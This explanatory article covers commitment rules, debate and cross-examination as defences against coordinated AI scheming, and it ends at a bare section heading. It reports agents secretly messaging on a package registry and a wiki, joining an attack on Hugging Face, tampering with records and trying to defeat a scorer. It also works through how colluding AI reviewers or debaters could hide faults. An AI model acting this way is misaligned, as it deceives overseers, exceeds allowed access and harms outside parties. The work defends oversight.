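# Making AI Systems Commit Before They Observe, as a Defense Against Coordinated Scheming

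## Coordinated scheming and what it means to commit first

Committing before observing is a proposed safeguard for groups of AI systems that work together or check one another. Each system must commit to its answer, prediction, plan or share of a problem before it sees what the other systems, or the people and programs monitoring them, have done. The safeguard is meant to guard against coordinated scheming, in which two or more AI systems together deceive their overseers to pursue aims the overseers do not share.

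Researchers have mostly studied scheming in single systems. *Scheming in the wild* (Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs, 2026) defines scheming as the covert pursuit of misaligned goals. A system is covert when it conceals its activities, objectives or capabilities from human oversight, and misaligned when its goals differ from the intentions or interests of its developers or deployers. An AI that openly deletes files against instructions is misaligned but not scheming. The paper reports 698 incidents of scheming or related behavior, none of them catastrophic, in transcripts that people posted on X between October 2025 and March 2026.

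Collusion, a broader term, means coordination between parties whose job is to compete with, check or stay independent of one another, whether or not they deceive an overseer. It is tacit when the parties reach it without any agreement or message, usually through repeated play. Overseers can look for collusion by reading what agents write, but agents may collude without writing about it. *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability* (Rose, Abdelnabi and colleagues, 2026) examined one environment in which agents colluded without any instruction to do so, and the agents put the coordination into words in only 2 of 229 collusive episodes. A commitment rule changes what each agent can know when it acts, so it does not depend on anyone spotting the collusion.

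### The message boards of 2026

In 2026 two groups of OpenAI's agents (AI models that carry out long tasks with software tools) shared information in ways the company had not intended. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes one case. Two employees of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, wrote it with a colleague from Redwood Research. In early July OpenAI was testing agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark of software hacking tasks, some of which were accidentally impossible. The agents were supposed to work in isolation, but they all downloaded software from one internal package registry, and some began leaving messages there. OpenAI also describes this communication as unexpected. By July 13 about 1,200 agents had sent more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 had joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that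 hosts AI models and datasets, mainly to find out how the benchmark's automated scorer worked. Sydney Von Arx and three co-authors describe the other case in collusion.wiki's *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board* (2026). Agents on a timed web-lookup task could read the internet but were not supposed to write to it. In May and June they nevertheless left most of some 18,000 posts on a nearly disused German-language wiki, where they asked for answers, pooled results and shared ways around their restrictions. Von Arx and the co-authors think the two groups of agents were distinct. According to Nolan's *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (2026), OpenAI confirmed the wiki case only after Reuters had reported it, and called it an instance of misalignment.

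Both cases were collusion, but it is harder to say whether they were coordinated scheming. METR had about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' reasoning, and at least 20% of those agents showed a clear interest in tampering with the record of their own actions. About 7% managed it, on a small scale. Wherever agents explained why, the target was the automated scorer, not a human. Fooling the scorer indirectly deceives the people who run it, but the aim was only a passing grade. The evidence from the wiki is more limited because Von Arx and colleagues could read only the posts, not the reasoning behind them.

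The incidents carry a more practical warning for commitment rules. OpenAI had designed its tests assuming that each agent worked alone. A rule that every agent must answer before seeing the others' answers depends on the same assumption.

### What an AI gains by seeing first

Suppose two AI reviewers, A and B, inspect the same program, which handles refunds for a shop and sometimes pays a customer twice. Both have found this fault and would rather hide it. Information they see before filing their reports can help them do so in three ways.

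If A sees the evidence before it reports, it can adapt its lie to fit. Suppose the overseer has a log that records one double payment. If A sees the log before it files its report, it can admit the double payment, blame a dropped network connection and say the program is sound. If A must file first, the obvious lie is that every refund went out once, which the log contradicts.

Police interviewers exploit the same weakness in people with a technique called Strategic Use of Evidence. *Verbal Deception and the Model Statement as a Lie Detection Tool* gives the example of a suspect caught on camera in a shopping mall where a robbery took place. The investigator asks where the suspect was without mentioning the footage. Truth tellers tend to be forthcoming, while liars tend to leave out the mall. Liars who begin to suspect that footage exists often change their statement to say they were in the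 mall but never in the shop. *The Science of Lie Detection by Verbal Cues* counts eight studies of the technique and considers it by far the most promising method that relies on a human interviewer. It adds that the interviewer must have reliable information, obtained independently and before the interview. The same condition applies to A, because without a log, a lie that A commits to in advance is as safe from detection as one it invents later.

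The agents on the package registry lacked this kind of knowledge. They worked out the answers to their tasks within hours, but after reading the benchmark's paper they believed that the scorer would also check how they had obtained them. As METR understands it, OpenAI ran no such check, and the agents could have passed by simply submitting the answers. Instead, they spent days on elaborate ways to defeat the check they expected. Agents shut down after submitting, so some left scripts to send the others information about the scorer. A few of the scripts worked, though the first revealed little more than that some process had read the answer file. Agents that submitted later could learn from earlier ones, which a single deadline for everyone would have prevented.

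**Matching an accomplice's story.** Now the overseer asks both reviewers to explain the double payment. A blames the network. If B can read A's report, B blames the network too, and the overseer takes the matching reports as confirmation. If B must write its report without seeing A's, B may blame a cashier who pressed a button twice, and their reports conflict.

Psychologists have tried this on pairs of people. In a study that *Detecting Deception within Small Groups* reviews, interviewers questioned the members of each pair separately. Lying pairs agreed less than truthful pairs did, but only on questions they had not anticipated, such as those about spatial details. Answers to those questions distinguished liars from truth tellers with 60 to 80% accuracy. Later studies mostly found the same, although in one, truthful pairs were more consistent on anticipated questions too. Separate questioning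 therefore seems to expose the parts of a story that accomplices have not agreed on beforehand. If A and B agreed on the network explanation yesterday, B can match A's report today without reading it.

**Checking that an accomplice kept to a deal.** Suppose the reviewers have agreed to hide the fault, but each worries that the other will expose it. In this example, with invented payoffs, if both hide the fault, the program passes and each gets 3. A reviewer who exposes the fault gets 2 whatever the other does. A reviewer who hides it while the other exposes it gets 0, because the overseer then knows that it lied. Each cell gives A's payoff, then B's.

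| | B hides the fault | B exposes the fault |
|---|---|---|
| A hides the fault | 3, 3 | 0, 2 |
| A exposes the fault | 2, 0 | 2, 2 |

Under simultaneous moves, each party acts without seeing the others' current move. If A thinks B will hide the fault with probability *p*, A's average payoff is 3*p* from hiding it and always 2 from exposing it, so A should keep to the deal only if *p* is above two-thirds. A Nash equilibrium is a set of choices from which no party can gain by changing its own choice alone. Leaving aside randomized choices, this game has two equilibria, one in which both reviewers hide the fault and one in which both expose it. The deal can therefore hold, but only if the reviewers trust each other a lot.

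Under sequential moves, the leader acts first and the follower sees that move before responding. Suppose A leads and hides the fault. B sees this and would get 3 by hiding it too but only 2 by exposing it, so B hides it. A can work this out in advance, so it no longer needs to trust B.

The result changes if the overseer pays 4 to a reviewer who alone exposes the fault. B then does better by exposing what A has hidden. A foresees that too, so the deal fails whether or not B can see A's report. With these payoffs, observation helps the reviewers only if they will work together again, because A can punish B for the betrayal next time. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI* (Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid, 2026) lists the ability to detect cheating and a credible way to punish it among the conditions for stable collusion. In a sealed-bid auction, nobody sees the other bids,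 so a cartel member can undercut the agreed price without immediate detection. Antitrust practitioners often recommend the format for this reason.

Agents on the registry took some care over whom to trust. METR found a few trades in which one agent offered to help maintain another's files if the other did the same. On July 13, after cases of impersonation, agents began to sign messages cryptographically. By the end of that day, at least 19 of them had posted keys and together sent 429 signed messages. However, agents checked signatures inconsistently, and at least one acted on a signed message without verifying the signature.

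### When one side's gain is the other's loss

A and B can both benefit from hiding the fault, at the overseer's expense. A and the overseer may have no such common interest. In a zero-sum game, where one party's gain is the other's loss, it matters a great deal who sees whose move.

Suppose A's report has two parts, A puts a false statement in one of them, and the overseer has time to recheck only one. If A knows which part the overseer will recheck, it puts the false statement in the other and always escapes detection. If the overseer knows where the false statement is, A never escapes. If neither knows the other's choice, neither can do better than picking a part at random with equal probability, which is the game's Nash equilibrium, and A escapes half the time. In a game like this, seeing the other party's choice before moving never hurts. The deal between A and B is different because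 A gains as much from moving first as B does from moving second. A commitment rule that protects an overseer from one AI may therefore do little about a deal between two.

### Fixing an output

A commitment here is an output fixed at a given moment so that nobody can change it later without detection. A good commitment is binding, meaning its author cannot swap the output for another, and hiding, meaning it reveals nothing about its content until someone opens it. A sealed, opaque envelope in the overseer's safe is both. Cryptographers get much the same effect for digital files with hashes, which are short fingerprints computed from a file's contents.

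Binding and hiding serve different purposes. Suppose A publishes its report at nine o'clock and B files at ten. A's report is binding, so A can no longer adapt its story to the log, but it is not hiding, so B can still copy A's explanation and see whether A kept to the deal. If both reviewers instead keep their drafts on private disks until the overseer produces the log, the drafts are hidden but not binding, and either reviewer can rewrite its own. With both properties, the two reports can arrive hours apart and the moves still count as simultaneous, because simultaneity depends on what each party knows when it chooses.

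Neither property stops A from telling B what is in A's envelope, which it could do on a message board like the one on the registry. Opening the envelopes also shows each reviewer what the other did. If A and B meet again on another program, the envelopes have only delayed each reviewer from checking whether the other kept the deal.

"Commitment" also commonly means a promise about future conduct. An overseer who announces that it will recheck one report in ten, and cannot back out, has committed to a policy. Firms that sign a certificate of independent bid determination attest that they have not consulted their competitors. Idowu and colleagues point out that the certificate makes prosecution easier but does not physically prevent the firms from talking. An agent on the registry used the word in this sense too when, recruiting for a risky experiment, it pressed another agent to "honor commit".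 Anyone who holds a locked report can compare it with the version its author later presents. To check a promise, they have to watch what its author does afterward, and a scheming AI has every reason to make promises freely.

Research has to show which of the three advantages prior commitment removes: fitting a lie to the evidence, matching an accomplice's story, or checking on a deal. It also has to show how much coordination needs none of them. Accomplices can rehearse a story before anyone asks for a report. Copies of one model may also make the same choice without exchanging messages, guided by what stands out to each copy before it has seen anything another copy did. *More than Independent* (Tan, Olhava and colleagues, 2026) calls this default salience.

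## Naming the answer before the debate begins

Debate is a proposal for supervising AI systems on questions that people cannot answer or check unaided. Two AI systems argue in front of a judge, who may know much less than they do. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) sets out the rules. Both agents see a question and state their answers, which may be the same. They then take turns making short statements. The judge reads the exchange and picks the agent who gave the most true and useful information. The game is zero-sum. During training, copies of a model would debate one another, and the verdicts would serve as rewards. After training, the model could answer questions without debating.

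The proposal depends on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie. Irving and colleagues hope that, if this is true, both agents tell the truth as convincingly as they can in every Nash equilibrium of the game. They regard the claim as empirical, and it may be true for some questions and judges but false for others.

"AI Safety via Debate" gives the example of a debate about where to go on vacation. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali. Alice objects that the traveler's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The debate stays short because it follows one line of argument and leaves out the beaches, the weather and every other destination. If Alice had said "Hawaii" instead of objecting to Bali, she would have lost under the rules, because Bob only had to beat Alaska and Bali was good enough to do that. If she could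 switch, Bob would have to beat Hawaii next, then whatever she named after that, and he would run out of turns. Fixing her answer at the start reduces the number of arguments an honest opponent must address.

The same idea lets a weak judge settle very large questions. Suppose Alice states how many primes lie below some enormous number, and how many of those lie in the lower half of the range. If her total is wrong, her count for at least one half must be wrong too. Bob says which half is wrong, Alice splits that half, and they continue until they disagree about whether a single number is prime, which the judge can test. This works only if Alice cannot revise her earlier counts. Otherwise, after each challenge, she could move the error into the half Bob had not picked.

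### The MNIST experiment

Irving and colleagues tested early commitment on MNIST, a standard collection of images of handwritten digits. Two players see an image that the judge cannot see. The honest player argues for the true digit, and the liar argues for a wrong one. They take turns revealing one pixel at a time, up to a total of four or six, and may reveal only nonzero pixels, which make up the pen stroke. Neither can fake a pixel, so the liar has to mislead the judge by choosing which real pixels to show.

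The judge is a small neural network that Irving and colleagues trained to recognize digits from a few randomly chosen pixels and then left unchanged. It names the right digit 48.2% of the time from four random pixels and 59.4% from six. With precommitment, each player names a digit before anyone reveals a pixel, and the player whose digit the judge scores higher at the end wins. Without precommitment, the liar doesn't name a digit. The judge picks the highest-scoring of all ten digits, and the liar wins if that pick is wrong.

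The untrained players chose pixels using Monte Carlo tree search, which explores many possible continuations of a game and favors the moves that turn out well. Each move used 10,000 rollouts, and each rollout ended with the judge scoring a full set of revealed pixels. To model precommitment, Irving and colleagues played a separate game for each of the nine possible lies about an image and gave the liar the win if any lie succeeded. Because the search is noisy, taking the best of nine results overstates the liar's success, so they averaged three games for each lie. Without that correction, the honest player's results with precommitment are a little over one point lower.

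| Pixels revealed | Who moves first | Honest wins, no precommitment | Honest wins, precommitment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Honest player | 51.0% | 83.8% |
| 4 | Liar | 68.4% | 86.7% |
| 4 | Average | 59.7% | 85.2% |
| 6 | Honest player | 67.4% | 87.4% |
| 6 | Liar | 81.5% | 90.4% |
| 6 | Average | 74.4% | 88.9% |

Precommitment cut the liar's average win rate from 40.3% to 14.8% with four pixels and from 25.6% to 11.1% with six. It also reduced the advantage of moving second. For the honest player, that advantage fell from 17.4 points to 2.9 with four pixels and from 14.1 to 3.0 with six.

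The game without precommitment is equivalent to one in which the liar names its digit after seeing all the pixels. Let *s*(*d*) be the judge's final score for digit *d*, and let *t* be the true digit. Without precommitment, the liar wins if some wrong digit *d* has *s*(*d*) > *s*(*t*). A liar that had to name a digit after the last pixel would choose the wrong digit with the highest score, so it would win under the same condition. With precommitment, the liar must choose one *d* at the start and push that digit's score above *s*(*t*), so the honest player has to keep *s*(*t*) above the score of one wrong digit instead of nine.

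The liar's commitment was binding but not hiding. The honest player knew the lie while choosing its pixels and could pick ones that were evidence against it. The improvement therefore combines two effects: the liar could not adapt its story, and the honest player knew which story to attack. If the liar had committed to a digit but kept it hidden until the last pixel, only the first effect would have remained. The experiment does not show how large each effect is.

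Using search in place of trained debaters helps separate the effect of the game's rules from the quality of anyone's training, because the players had full access to the judge and searched afresh on every image, which brought them close to ideal play. For the same reason, the experiment cannot show that trained debaters would learn to play this well. Some of the numbers also reflect quirks of the game. Successful lies clustered on the digits 8 and 9, probably because the honest player could not reveal a blank spot where an 8 would have ink. Words are harder to check than pixels because a debater can make them up. The players also could not collude, since Irving and colleagues decided in advance that one of them would be honest.

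### Speaking in turn or at the same time

In most debates between language models, the experimenters assign each debater an answer, so neither can change it. The experimenters still have to decide whether a debater sees its opponent's latest argument before writing its own.

In an influential early experiment, *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) had two models defend opposing answers to questions about a story that the judge could not read. In each of three rounds, the models wrote their arguments simultaneously, having seen only the earlier rounds. Language-model judges chose the right answer 76% of the time and human judges 88%, compared with 48% and 60% without debate. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) used the same turn rule and reports that judge accuracy rose four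 points after the debaters had trained.

*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) compared the two turn orders. In the sequential debates, Bob could read Alice's latest argument before answering it, but Alice could not answer Bob's last argument. The paper found no significant difference in how often judges reached the right answer.

A year later, *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) found that speaking order affected who won a good deal. Four models debated 145 moral dilemmas and matters of opinion, with a weaker model as judge. In five of the six pairings, the judge favored the second speaker in sequential debates far more often than chance would explain.

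The two findings are compatible. Kenton and his co-authors measured accuracy, and they randomized whether the correct answer came first. A judge's bias toward the second speaker would therefore favor the correct answer in some debates and the wrong one in others, and average accuracy may barely change. Carro and her co-authors could not measure accuracy because their questions had no agreed answers.

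Their result may also overstate the advantage of speaking second. Before each sequential debate, the first speaker read a description of the judge that the experimenters had written to clash with the model's own views, and then chose its side. Models often switched to the side that such a judge would favor. But the actual judge had no such views, and models in these experiments were more persuasive when they defended what they believed. The second speaker got the remaining side, so it may often have had the easier case regardless of speaking order.

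Because of this bias, the same group used simultaneous turns in its next experiment. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) showed people debates about unfamiliar scientific and technological topics. The share who chose the correct claim rose from 41.3% before the debate to 57.6% after it. Results for AI judges were mixed. The experiment did not include sequential debates, so it does not show whether simultaneous turns contributed to these results. On present evidence, simultaneous turns are a sensible way to keep a debate fair, but these experiments have not shown that they make judges more accurate.

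*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tests a format in which one model proposes a solution to a coding or logic problem and a second model, the critic, declares whether it agrees before either makes a speech. The critic cannot switch sides later. In three of five pairings of debaters and judges, the judge was better at telling right solutions from wrong ones with this format than when it heard the proposer alone. Nearly all the improvement came from the critic's opening, and removing the later speeches left 94 to 99% of verdicts unchanged in those three pairings. Because the critic could never change its stance, the comparison does not show what the commitment itself added.

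In 2026, Arcadia Alignment, a research group that studies debate, similarly found that adding a critic helped it select correct solutions on some tasks, but choosing more damaging critiques made almost no further difference. The group tested this by sampling many critiques of each proposed solution and comparing an ordinary critique with the ones that most lowered the judge's opinion of the proposer.

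If one independent critique supplies most of the benefit, a critic that agrees with a wrong answer removes most of it. Elasky and his co-authors found that their critics erred mainly by endorsing wrong solutions rather than inventing faults in right ones, even though no one had asked them to collude.

### When both debaters name the same false answer

Committing early makes a lying debater easier to refute, but only if the other debater tries to refute it. Two debaters who want to deceive the judge can name the same false answer. In the MNIST game, they would then tie no matter which pixels they revealed, so neither would have a reason to prefer one pixel to another.

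The commitment rule can even help debaters who collude. Naming answers openly lets each debater check that the other has kept to the deal, and sealing the answers doesn't stop them from giving one they agreed on beforehand. Once both have answered, the rule against switching discourages them from breaking the deal. A debater who has named the false answer can still criticize its rival's reasons, but if it abandons that answer, it loses, as Alice did when she switched to Hawaii.

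Zero-sum rewards are the usual defense against collusion, because the debaters have no reward to share and each can gain by exposing the other. Irving and colleagues considered and rejected rewarding both agents when both are honest. Nobody has a definition of honesty that could be applied in advance, so the agents could collude on statements that sound consistent but are all false. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) describes the resulting bargain as "I won't tell on you if you don't tell on me".

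*When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?* (2025) reports that competing debaters mislead judges with fake evidence and overconfident claims. It proposes rewarding both debaters for information that reduces uncertainty about the correct answer, instead of making them compete. This would remove the incentive to mislead if the judge could measure that information reliably. But a judge who doesn't know the correct answer has to estimate how informative the debaters are, and may give a high rating to two who tell the same false story.

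Zero-sum rewards have limits of their own, which a simple calculation brings out. Suppose that when both debaters name the same false answer, the judge accepts it and each wins half the time. If one names the truth instead, it wins with probability *q*. A debater who cares only about winning will break the deal whenever *q* is above one-half. Now suppose that each debater also wants the judge to believe the false answer, and values that at *v*, where 1 is the value of a win. Keeping the deal is worth ½ + *v*. Breaking it is worth *q* + (1 − *q*)*v*, because the judge may still believe the lie. The deal therefore survives when

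*v* > 1 − 1/(2*q*).

The judge's accuracy in debates with assigned sides roughly estimates *q*, the rate at which the truth beats a falsehood. At the 88% that Khan and his co-authors measured for human judges, debaters keep the deal if deceiving the judge is worth more than about 0.43 of a win. At the 57.6% from the 2026 experiment by Carro and colleagues, that threshold falls to 0.13. If *q* is below one-half, because the judge already believes the falsehood and will not change its mind, both debaters do best to name the falsehood even if neither wants to deceive. The debaters in those experiments were not scheming, so the figures only illustrate how much the threshold depends on the judge.

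Zero-sum scoring sets the debaters' rewards within the game, but coordinated schemers by definition also have goals outside it. Training might remove those goals by rewarding whichever debater breaks the deal. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) come closest to testing this in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. They trained a model on mathematics problems, with a weaker model as judge. The model played both Alice, who wrote a solution, and Bob, who criticized it. The judge voted eight times on whether Alice's answer was correct. Alice's reward was the share of votes in her favor, and Bob's was the rest. When Alice trained without Bob, she learned to convince the judge that wrong answers were correct. With Bob as critic, the judge stayed reliable for much longer, and the share of correct answers peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without him.

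In one version, the experimenters deliberately weakened the judge and instructed both players to mislead. Alice was to give a wrong answer, and Bob was to steer the judge to the wrong conclusion, which meant defending Alice's answer whenever it was wrong. Early in training, Alice did as instructed, and Bob often overlooked her blatant errors or conceded that flawed mathematics was right. Later, Alice ignored the instruction and solved the problems, and the share of correct answers peaked at about the same level as in debates without the instructions. Bob, however, kept inventing errors in Alice's work, and the judge often believed him. The players' behavior differed because Bob lost reward by defending Alice's wrong answers but gained it by attacking her right ones.

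This is encouraging evidence against collusion, though the players had little reason of their own to collude. Their instructions came from a prompt, and nothing suggests that they had a lasting aim that deception would serve. Kenton, Janzer and their co-authors call it a relatively mild test and leave learned misbehavior for future work. Rewards also cannot reinforce a betrayal that neither debater ever tries. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) argues that debate training could help produce honest systems, but Elasky and colleagues point out that this argument needs assumptions about how widely the debaters explore during training.

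The debaters might also attack the scoring. Irving and colleagues warned in 2018 that a capable agent could hack the debate software so that both sides win forever. That possibility is less remote now that agents on OpenAI's package registry have spent days trying to defeat an automated scorer. Bob could win by reporting an attempted hack, but he has no reason to report one that has succeeded, because he is already winning.

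A more direct remedy is to assign the debaters opposite answers, as Khan and colleagues did. The 2024 experiments by Kenton and colleagues included a looser version, in which one debater defended the answer it would have given on its own and the other had to oppose it. The first debater's choice was right on 88% of questions about a text, 84% of questions without one and 71% of questions with images. A second copy of the model, free to choose, would probably have made the same mistake on many of the rest. Weak judges spotted these wrong answers much more often when an opponent had to disagree than when a single model argued its case and answered the judge's questions. The researchers left for future work a version in which both debaters choose freely and may pick the same answer.

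Assigning answers guarantees that somebody argues for the other side, provided the truth is among the answers on offer, but it does not guarantee that this debater tries to win. In their 2026 experiment, Carro and colleagues worried that the debater defending the false claim, a model trained to be truthful, would drift toward its opponent's position and restate it in different words, so they required every argument to fit a broader true or false view of the topic. Debaters' freedom in how they argue could also work against the truth, because a colluding debater could accept the true answer as its assignment and then argue for it badly.

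## Questioning copies that have not seen the later argument

A debater who has named an answer can still change what its other statements mean. Researchers at OpenAI met this problem in the second half of 2019, when they had people debate to find out which rules favor honesty. *Writeup*, a 2020 account of that work by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, describes debates on physics problems between two people who understood the physics. One honestly defended the right answer against the other's worse one. A typical question asks whether the water level rises, falls or stays the same when a floating ice cube containing a large air bubble melts. The researchers wanted judges who lacked the physics to find the right answer more than 90% of the time, after at most ten minutes with each debate.

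Free-form debates did not work reliably, even with smart, motivated judges who spent about an hour on them. Dishonest debaters ignored questions, pretended to misunderstand them or raised new ones to take over the conversation. The team then tried stricter formats, including precommitment, but a dishonest debater could commit to a claim and decide later what it meant. The MNIST experiment did not have this problem, because a liar who had named an 8 could not later claim to have meant something else.

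### A claim with two meanings

Suppose Alice wants the judge to accept a false conclusion, Y. She argues in two steps:

1. X is true.
2. If X is true, then Y is true.

X is ambiguous between X₁, which is true but does not imply Y, and X₂, which implies Y but is false. Bob can attack only one step at a time. If he attacks the claim that X is true, Alice says she meant X₁, and if he attacks the inference from X to Y, she says she meant X₂. Barnes and her co-authors compare this to the motte-and-bailey fallacy, in which someone makes a bold claim and retreats to a modest one when challenged. Alice has the advantage because she picks a reading after seeing which step Bob attacks.

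The trick came up in a debate about an iceberg with a large air bubble, floating in a tub of water. The dishonest debater argued that when the air escapes, the iceberg sinks lower and its displacement (the amount of water it pushes aside) increases, so water spills over the side. But a floating object displaces its own weight in water, and the air weighs almost nothing, so the iceberg's total displacement barely changes when the air leaves. The displacement of the ice alone (X₁) increases because ice takes up the space below the waterline that air took up before, but that does not make the tub overflow. The tub would overflow if the displacement of the whole iceberg, air included (X₂), increased, which it does not.

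Bob could try to explain this to the judge, but the rules gave him 250 characters for his argument in each round, and Barnes and colleagues found that such explanations did not work reliably. If there were only two readings, he could also ask Alice which one she meant. The trick becomes dangerous when a term has more readings than the judge has time to sort out, and "the displacement due to the iceberg" had several others. For example, it could refer to displaced air as well as water, and "weight" has two meanings that differ slightly because air buoys the iceberg.

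### How cross-examination works

The remedy that the team settled on is cross-examination, in which a debater questions a copy of its opponent from an earlier point in the debate. It works as follows:

1. Alice makes a statement, and the system saves a copy of her as she was immediately afterward.
2. At any later point, Bob can pick that statement and write a question about it, in up to 200 characters.
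3. The saved copy answers, also in up to 200 characters. It has seen the debate up to its own statement and nothing after it, so it does not know which step Bob will attack.
4. Bob can put the same question to fresh copies, perhaps ten times. The copies cannot communicate with one another.
5. Bob can quote a question and its answer to the judge in place of an argument of his own. The transcript names the debater who answered.

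The questioning happens outside the main debate, so it takes none of the judge's time unless Bob quotes from it. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes this procedure as erasing an opponent's memory of the current debate and asking it to commit to whether a proposition is true or false.

In the iceberg debate, Bob asks the copies whether "displacement" covers both the ice and the air or only the ice. If they say only the ice, he attacks the second step, because more ice under water does not make the tub overflow. If they say both, he attacks the first step, because the air has escaped rather than sunk. He can quote their answer if Alice later changes hers, and if the copies disagree, he can quote the conflicting answers. Alice must therefore settle the details of her argument before she knows where Bob will attack, or risk contradicting herself.

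The risk depends on how many questions Bob may ask. If each copy independently says "only the ice" nine times in ten, ten questions have a 65% chance of producing at least one conflict. If the copies are evenly split, the chance is 99.8%. Honest debaters face some risk too. If their copies misspeak in 1% of answers, ten questions have about a 10% chance of producing at least one mistake, and the rules let the questioner show the judge only the answer that suits him. A judge who also saw how often each answer came up could distinguish an occasional mistake from a deliberate strategy.

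A saved copy is an unusual commitment. It is binding because Alice cannot alter it, and it covers every question Bob might ask about her statement, including ones she never thought to address in writing. It is not hiding, because Bob may question it as much as the rules allow before he chooses his objection, so he sees what he has to refute, as the honest player does in the MNIST game.

Barnes and her co-authors give a worked example about counting primes. Alice claims there are nine primes up to 20, but there are eight. Bob objects, and the debate narrows to her claim that five of them are no greater than 10. The true number is four (2, 3, 5 and 7). Alice says there are two primes "between 5 and 10" and adds them to the three primes up to 5 to get five. Her argument depends on whether "between" includes 5.

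| Meaning of "between 5 and 10" | Primes in the range | Are there two? | Can Alice add them to the primes up to 5? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 or more, up to 10 | 5 and 7 | Yes | No, because she would count 5 twice |
| More than 5, up to 10 | 7 | No | Yes |

Before objecting, Bob asks a copy of Alice to define "between" using the symbols >, < and =. The copy replies that it means greater than 5 and at most 10. Bob then objects that this range contains only one prime, which the judge can verify by checking five numbers. If the copy had included 5, Bob would have accepted the count and objected to the addition.

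### From PSPACE to NEXP

To work out how hard a question debate can settle, theorists model the judge as a fast computer program and the debaters as players of unlimited ability. "Fast" means that the program's running time grows polynomially with the length of the question, *n*, as *n*² or *n*³ do, rather than exponentially, as 2ⁿ does. The theorists then ask which problems the judge decides correctly when both debaters play as well as possible.

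Irving, Christiano and Amodei showed in 2018 that ordinary debate can solve any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. Ordinary debate can't solve problems outside PSPACE because the judge reads only a short transcript. A computer could work out which debater would win by trying every possible debate in turn and reusing the same memory, so it would never need much more memory than one transcript takes up.

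Cross-examination extends debate to problems in NEXP. A problem is in NEXP if every "yes" answer has a proof, possibly exponentially long, that a computer could check in exponential time. NEXP contains all of PSPACE, and complexity theorists think it is much larger. An exponentially long proof is too long for a debater to write out or a judge to read, but the copies make it possible to check one without writing it down.

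Suppose Alice makes a false claim about the outcome of a computation with 2¹⁰⁰ steps. As with counting primes in an enormous range, she and Bob can repeatedly halve the computation to find the error, reaching a single step after 100 rounds. But to pick the right half, Bob must know exactly what Alice claims the computer's memory contains at the halfway point. If that memory is larger than the whole transcript, she can only describe it roughly. One reading of her description may fit the first half of the computation and another may fit the second, and she can choose between them after Bob has picked a half. This is the iceberg trick again, but there may now be exponentially many readings, so Bob cannot make her commit to one with any practical number of ordinary questions.

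With cross-examination, Bob can ask a copy of Alice saved at the start of the debate for any single bit of the memory at any step. The copy has no information about which half of the computation is in dispute, so it cannot adapt its answer. Its most common answers to all of Bob's possible questions form a complete but unwritten record of the computation, which Bob uses to choose the faulty half each time. When one step remains, it involves few enough bits for the judge to check. If Alice then gives a bit that differs from the record, Bob asks the early copy for that bit several times and quotes the contradiction.

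The copies can replace a written document because a copy's answer to one question cannot depend on what Bob asks elsewhere. Complexity theorists had already used this idea in proofs about a weak verifier who questions two powerful witnesses in separate rooms.

The result rests on strong assumptions. Barnes and her co-authors assume that, because the debaters are copies of one model, each knows everything the other knows, so Bob can predict what Alice's copies will say. But two copies that work on opposite sides of a question may learn different things about it. Both the PSPACE and the NEXP results also assume debaters with unlimited computing power. Barnes and Christiano conclude in *Debate update* (December 2020) that if the debaters are limited to polynomial time, the judge can trust only answers in a class called MA, which have a short proof that a fast program can check using some randomness.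 The main obstacle is that Bob may know a long argument is wrong without being able to find the error.

### Writing the whole computation down

Later theory tries to avoid assuming that debaters have unlimited computing power. In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) require that an honest debater be able to win with a polynomial amount of work, even against a dishonest opponent with unlimited computing power, and that the judge need far less work than either debater. Their protocols use cross-examination, which they credit to Barnes and Christiano. They define it as letting both the debaters and the judge question independent copies that cannot communicate, and the judge need not read the whole transcript. They point out that such copies are easy to make with language models, because one can query the same model again with the earlier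 messages removed.

In the simplest of these protocols, Alice writes out every step of her computation, Bob names one step that he says is wrong, and the judge checks only that step. There is no need to question a copy, because Alice completes the document before Bob chooses a step and so cannot adapt it to his choice. This is practical only when the computation is short enough for her to write out, but the number of human judgments stays the same however many steps there are.

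*Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) calculates how little the judge has to read. Alice lists the output of every logic gate in a circuit, and Bob points to a gate whose output does not follow from its inputs. The judge reads the gate's location, its output and its two inputs. For a circuit with a million gates, that comes to about 23 bits, of which 20 are for the location and three are for the output and inputs.

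People disagree, so a step that depends on human judgment may have no single correct output. The 2023 paper's example is a review of studies on whether caffeine helps college students learn. Alice leaves out one study and says there is a 75% chance that a human rater would find a clear flaw in its methods. If Bob disputes this, human raters look at the study, and Alice wins if the share who find a clear flaw is close enough to 75%. If he accepts her figure, the debaters randomly draw "flawed", with 75% probability, or "not flawed" and go on to the next step.

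Brown-Cohen and colleagues do rely on questioning copies to make the draw fair. If Alice or Bob chose the random number alone, it could control the outcome. Instead, each asks an independent copy of the other for a number between 0 and 1. They add the two numbers and drop anything before the decimal point, so that 0.7 and 0.6 give 0.3. Neither copy has seen the other's number, so neither can choose its own to cancel it out, and the result is random as long as at least one of the numbers is. In cryptography, people who toss a coin over the phone get the same protection by committing to their choices before seeing each other's.

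With this procedure, the honest side wins at least 60% of the time if small errors in predicting human judgment do not add up to a large error in the final answer. Repeating the debate and taking the majority verdict makes the right outcome more likely.

### Trying it with people

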